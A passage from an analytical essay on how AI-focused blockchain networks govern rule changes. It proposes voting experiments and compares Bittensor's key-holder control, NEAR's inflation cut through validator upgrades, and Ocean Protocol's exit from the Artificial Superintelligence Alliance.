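Networks could start by classifying past proposals to change their voting rules. Independent reviewers would record who stood to gain or lose voting power from each proposal, whether it passed, and what happened afterwards. The threshold for changing the rules was probably too high if members often rejected reforms and then adopted similar ones after an accident, and probably too low if successful amendments usually increased their proposers' power. The reviewers should judge each proposal before they learn how it turned out, because almost any rejected reform can look wise after a disaster.

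Researchers could also test the theory directly with voting records. Barberà and Jackson suggest using past votes in the US Senate to estimate how often each senator supports change, then checking whether those who support it most also oppose higher thresholds. Public ledgers would make the same test easy for a token network. If voters' past votes did little to predict their positions on thresholds, the model would be a poor guide to how networks change their rules.

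An experiment could measure how often people exclude one another. Organisers would put volunteers in groups of five, give each person a random preference on every proposal and pay them whenever the result matched it. Any member could propose a new voting rule. Gafni's model implies that three of the five will eventually exclude the other two. Some groups would need a simple majority to change the rule, others would need four votes or all five, and others would use a rule that expired every ten rounds. Each version would need about 93 groups, or 465 people, to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in exclusion from 50 to 30 per cent of groups.

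The same experiment could measure lock-in. Halfway through, the organisers would change the payments so that the original rule began to cost everyone money, then count how many rounds each group took to replace it. In half the groups, members should be free to leave with their earnings, because the threat of departure may restrain a majority more than any threshold does.

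## What happened in working networks

Until someone runs such experiments, the best evidence comes from networks that have changed their rules. Bittensor is the most relevant because it pays for AI work directly, but its documented procedure has often differed from the one in force.

### From one key to three

Originally, whoever held a single privileged key, called sudo, could change Bittensor's settings, create subnets and upgrade the software. Bittensor's documentation from December 2024 describes the risk of a thief using this key to take over the network.

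By February 2024, Bittensor had published rules that divided this power between two bodies. The three-member Triumvirate proposed changes, and a Senate of leading validators had to approve each one by a majority before a Triumvirate member could put it into effect.

According to Bittensor, a validator could claim one of the Senate's 12 seats without an election if it had more than 2 per cent of the network's stake behind it, including stake delegated by other holders. Token holders therefore chose senators indirectly, by deciding which validators to back. Approval required a majority of the filled seats. In Bittensor's example, only three validators have joined, so two approvals are enough, and those two could represent little more than 4 per cent of the stake.

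Senators in Bittensor could block a change but not propose one. Bittensor's account of the Senate describes the procedure but doesn't report whether senators ever blocked anything.

The Triumvirate may also have been able to act without the Senate. According to a roadmap that Bittensor's developers drafted in February 2026, any two of the three key-holders controlled sudo, and they had held their keys since early in the network's history. If they could already use those keys to upgrade the software in 2024, the Senate's consent was a weaker safeguard than the documentation suggested.

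| Period | Procedure in Bittensor's documents | Who could upgrade the software |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Senate | One privileged key | Whoever held the key |
| 2024 | The Triumvirate proposes and the Senate approves | Uncertain, since the Triumvirate may have been able to act alone |
| February 2026 | Review by validators and subnet owners, as a plan | Any two of the three key-holders |
| June 2026 | The same plan, which one draft described as live | Any two of the three key-holders |
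| November 2026 | The same plan, still not in force | Any two of the three key-holders |

On 24 June 2026, one site still explained how to vote in Bittensor's Senate, while a draft that Bittensor's developers had edited five days earlier described the new review system as "live as of June 24th, 2026". By July, Bittensor's main documentation contradicted both, stating that developers had removed the Senate's code and that the new system was still a design. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* filing cites the network's software and also finds no voting system in it, but the filing's table of leaders still lists senators.

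### Covenant AI leaves

In April 2026, a month after participants finished training its 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, of keeping effective control of it. Steeves denied this. The price of TAO fell by about 18 per cent.

Bittensor's documents support part of the complaint. Two unnamed key-holders could change any rule without asking miners, validators or subnet owners. Steeves had conceded in February that the chain was not fully decentralised, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. He announced at the same event that he had stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive, and argued that a network controlled by a small group couldn't be called unstoppable.

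The charge against Steeves personally is harder to check. Blockworks lists him as a core developer at the Rao Foundation, a separate organisation that develops Bittensor's core software and runs the machines that add blocks to its chain. That work gives him influence over what reaches the Triumvirate, but two of its members must approve each upgrade. TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s Spec 401 Upgrade Removes Friction for New Subnet Builders* reports that the Opentensor Foundation attributed the version that went live in April to the Triumvirate. Because the members are anonymous, outsiders can't judge how independent of Steeves they are. Neither Covenant's charge nor his denial has been proved.

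Traders may have sold TAO because they believed Covenant, or because they expected the network to earn less without one of its best-known developers. The fall in price therefore doesn't show who was right. Holders who had no part in the dispute also lost money.

Covenant's departure didn't change who held the keys. The first rule to change afterwards governed who could own a subnet. TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* covered the dispute alongside a proposal called Conviction, which it described as a protection against malicious takeovers. Conviction measures how much someone has committed to a subnet and for how long. In late May, Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that Conviction had reached the main network.

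A sufficiently committed participant could use Conviction to take a subnet from its owner. In May, TAO Daily gave the threshold as 10 per cent and said it would apply only to subnets more than a year old. The key-holders still had to enable takeovers in a separate transaction. According to *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026), subnet ownership was open to challenge by July. The new rule made it easier to replace subnet owners, but not the key-holders.

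### What the key-holders could change quickly

Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* lists 11 upgrades in July and August 2026, or about one every six days. Each amendment to Tezos takes ten weeks.

The Rao Foundation's *Runtime 431 (proposed)* and *Runtime 452 (proposed)* describe the same procedure for upgrading the network in July and August. The foundation published the new code, its automated build system gave the first of two approvals, and the Triumvirate then had to give the second. Before each upgrade took effect, anyone with the right tools could rebuild the software from the published code and check that it matched the proposal, but outsiders had no vote to stop the upgrade.

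The developers changed the formula for dividing new coins among subnets especially often. In December 2025 they switched from using the price of each subnet's token to using the amount of TAO flowing in and out of the subnet, according to Bittensor's February roadmap. They had revised that formula by May, and in July they went back to prices. A second upgrade in July sharply reduced rewards for subnets that fell below a level of demand set by the market. Token holders affected the rewards through their trades but didn't vote on the formula. The February roadmap said the community was expected to review such changes first, although the software didn't require it.

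An upgrade in October ended the fixed split of rewards within each subnet. According to Bittensor, a subnet's owner may now take up to 33 per cent, up from 18, and change the split once a week, as long as miners get at least 33 per cent. Nobody's share changed on the day of the upgrade, but an owner can now cut the miners' share from 41 per cent to 33. The miners' main protection is that they can move their processors elsewhere.

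Central control also made it possible to fix a problem quickly. An upgrade in August changed the test for taking over a subnet and apparently made takeovers cheaper. The next upgrade, later that month, set the threshold at 18 per cent and raised the cost above its earlier level. A ten-week procedure would have left the weaker test in force much longer, though a longer review might have caught the problem before the first upgrade took effect.

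Participants had some informal power. Validators have at times responded to subnet owners they considered dishonest by scoring the subnet's work so that the software destroyed its rewards instead of paying them out. They could not use this method to reject an upgrade.

### A plan whose dates keep moving

At the February event, Steeves promised decentralised governance before the end of 2026. By May he expected it that summer. Developers merged the code into a development branch on 9 June, but a guide for Bittensor users still described it as unfinished on 11 June. In a roadmap published the same month, Steeves set a target of about December 2027 for full decentralisation.

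By November, Bittensor had missed the summer target for the new system, and neither of the two upcoming releases on its list included it. Bittensor could still meet the original target of the end of 2026, but little time remained.

The plan has changed since February. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* described an earlier version in which the Foundation would control most of the accounts allowed to submit proposals, and reviewers would initially have only an hour to object. The current version is more open, with community proposers and a 24-hour review, although TAO Daily also reported that few people had taken part in the discussion.

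The earlier plan would also have let validators and subnet owners each replace one member of the Triumvirate every six months, but the current version leaves this out. According to Bittensor, changing the Triumvirate's membership would follow the same procedure as any other privileged change, so the Triumvirate would have to approve its own replacements. That comes close to a self-maintaining rule, although the reviewers could reject a replacement.

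Even after developers deploy the code, the software needs about 30 days of stake records before a validator can qualify for a seat, so the validators' half of the review body could start empty.

It is also unclear who will employ the key-holders if the Opentensor Foundation dissolves. According to TAO Daily, the foundation intends to do so once the network can run without it. If the new system is not in force by then, someone will have to decide who keeps the keys.

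Bittensor's developers had two automated AI reviewers examine the code for the new governance system. The reviewers could advise the developers but had no vote. On 3 June, in the last verdict before the merge, one reviewer rated the code safe and the other gave it a thumbs-down. The developers merged it six days later, perhaps after fixing what the second reviewer had criticised.

The transition involves control of the machines that run the blockchain as well as voting on upgrades. In February Steeves also said the Foundation would spread these machines among several organisations within six months. But in October Blockworks reported that the Rao Foundation still ran them and that only approved machines could add blocks. Developers now aim to complete this change within about a year. Until they do, any decision by the new reviewers will depend on machines that one organisation operates.

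One obstacle to opening block production to outside operators is a tool that hides pending transactions from traders who would exploit them. The tool relies on a single encryption key held by whichever machine is producing the next block. That is acceptable while the Foundation chooses the operators, but developers must redesign the tool before outsiders can replace them.

### NEAR's failed vote and the upgrade that followed

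Recent disputes on NEAR, a blockchain that promotes itself as a base for AI agents, have been about money. In summer 2025, two community organisations, HOT DAO and LiNEAR, asked validators to cut the maximum rate at which the network issues new coins from 5 to 2.5 per cent a year. Supporters argued in *Reduce Inflation for NEAR Protocol* that transaction fees destroyed only about 0.1 per cent of the supply each year, leaving actual inflation at about 4.9 per cent.

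Blockworks' *NEAR’s inflation reduction vote fails pass threshold* reports that the proposal to cut inflation won a simple majority but missed the required 66.67 per cent. DL News reported that more than 90 per cent of the validators who took part supported the cut, but that the vote lacked a quorum. Both accounts can be right if the threshold applied to all stake, including stake that didn't vote. For example, if 55 per cent of all stake voted in favour, 5 per cent voted against and 40 per cent didn't vote, the proposal would have about 92 per cent of the votes cast but only 55 per cent of all stake.

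NEAR made the cut despite the failed vote. In October 2025 the NEAR Foundation (2025) backed a software upgrade containing the lower limit. The upgrade would take effect only if validators with 80 per cent of the stake behind block production adopted it. NEAR's technology chief, Bowen Wang, told The Defiant that validators had 30 days to decide and that the network had upgraded this way since launch. The validators adopted the upgrade, according to The Defiant's *NEAR Cuts Inflation Rate by Half Despite Failed Community Vote*.

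The 80 per cent threshold is higher, but it may have been easier to reach. Validators vote for an upgrade by installing new software, and many operators probably install new releases routinely. In the earlier vote, validators had to make a separate decision to support the proposal, and those who did nothing made it more likely to fail. Brave New Coin reported that one staking company refused the upgrade and urged other validators to examine changes before installing them.

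Wang said that House of Stake, NEAR's new governance system, would decide such questions in future. Token holders vote in it directly or through delegates, a Security Council ratifies the result, and developers put the decision into code. In 2026 House of Stake voted to end a rebate of transaction fees to application developers. Illia Polosukhin, who had designed the rebate, told The Defiant that the vote was "a great test" of the system's authority over economic rules.

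*NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance* (Brooks, 2026) reports that House of Stake approved another cut in maximum issuance in November 2026, from 2.5 to 1.6 per cent over 24 months. The network would eventually issue about 57,300 coins a day instead of 89,500. If the same share of coins remained staked, the yearly return on staking would fall from 5.27 to 3.37 per cent. These figures are consistent, since each falls by 36 per cent. But the article is labelled "Generated by" above its author's name, and NEAR's own voting record would be better evidence.

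The Security Council still has to ratify the decision, and validators have to adopt it. If the usual 80 per cent threshold applies, validators with slightly more than 20 per cent of the stake can block the cut, which would reduce their own income from staking. Bittensor's miners had no similar power to block the October upgrade, which let subnet owners reduce the miners' share.

### An alliance that lost a member

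The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance began in 2024 as a merger of the tokens of three organisations: Fetch.ai, which develops software agents; SingularityNET, which runs a marketplace for AI services; and Ocean Protocol, which helps people share data. They announced the plan in March, and token holders voted on it in April. The organisations' leaders had designed the proposal, and holders could accept or reject it but had little chance to rewrite it in the few weeks before the vote.

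The merger combined the tokens but left the organisations separate, each with its own leadership. In October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation announced that it was leaving. Fetch.ai and Ocean then argued publicly over whether Ocean had been entitled to convert and move a large holding of tokens, and Ocean denied wrongdoing.

Token holders had voted to bring the networks together, but a foundation could withdraw one of them just by announcing it. Leaving was also simpler for the foundation than for people who had already swapped their Ocean tokens for the alliance's. A merger agreement could specify how a member may leave, whether its token holders must approve, and what happens to tokens they have already exchanged.

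The alliance's leaders had justified the merger partly by the need to compete with large AI companies, so progress in AI had some influence on how they organised the networks. But the vote concerned tokens and didn't limit what any AI system could do.

### Rules that did not follow the technology

Steeves recalled that some of Bittensor's best subnets of 2023 and 2024 had mostly spent their rewards on credits for OpenAI's models. By 2026, participants were training large models themselves. Yet the reasons given for new rules in Bittensor's list of upgrades are rewards, takeovers, trading and reliability, and the list does not mention that AI systems had become more capable.

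A forthcoming Bittensor release will include service credits with daily spending caps. The caps resemble the spending limit discussed earlier, but they don't depend on agents' abilities. The release will also add wallets designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. So the developers can prepare for a new technology when they recognise it as a threat, at least when it threatens the coins themselves.

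NEAR's votes on issuance and fees also concerned the value of its coins. We therefore can't tell from either network's experience whether participants would notice a dangerous new ability in time, or agree to restrict an agent that was earning them money.

### Why these cases cannot rank the procedures

NEAR kept its validators largely together while Bittensor lost Covenant and the alliance lost Ocean, but this does not establish that NEAR's procedure is the best of the three. If every procedure carried the same one-in-three chance of losing a major member over two years, at least two of three networks would lose one about 26 per cent of the time by luck alone. These cases also attracted attention partly because of their disputes, and a fair comparison would include networks where nothing newsworthy happened.

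The networks also faced different decisions. A cut in issuance mainly affects income, whereas Bittensor's key-holders can change almost any rule. Covenant objected to who controlled the network. Ocean left an alliance whose member organisations had kept separate leaderships. The same disputes might have arisen even if the networks had swapped procedures.

None of the three networks is an example of a single procedure, either. NEAR combines direct voting and delegation with approval by a council and by validators. Bittensor's record under the Triumvirate is evidence about control by a few key-holders, but not about how well enact by default works, because the network hasn't yet used that procedure for upgrades.

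The most useful missing information is about changes that didn't happen. Bittensor could publish the results of any Senate votes and a list of upgrades the Triumvirate refused to sign. Without these, observers can count only the upgrades that went through, so they can't tell how many bad ones were stopped.
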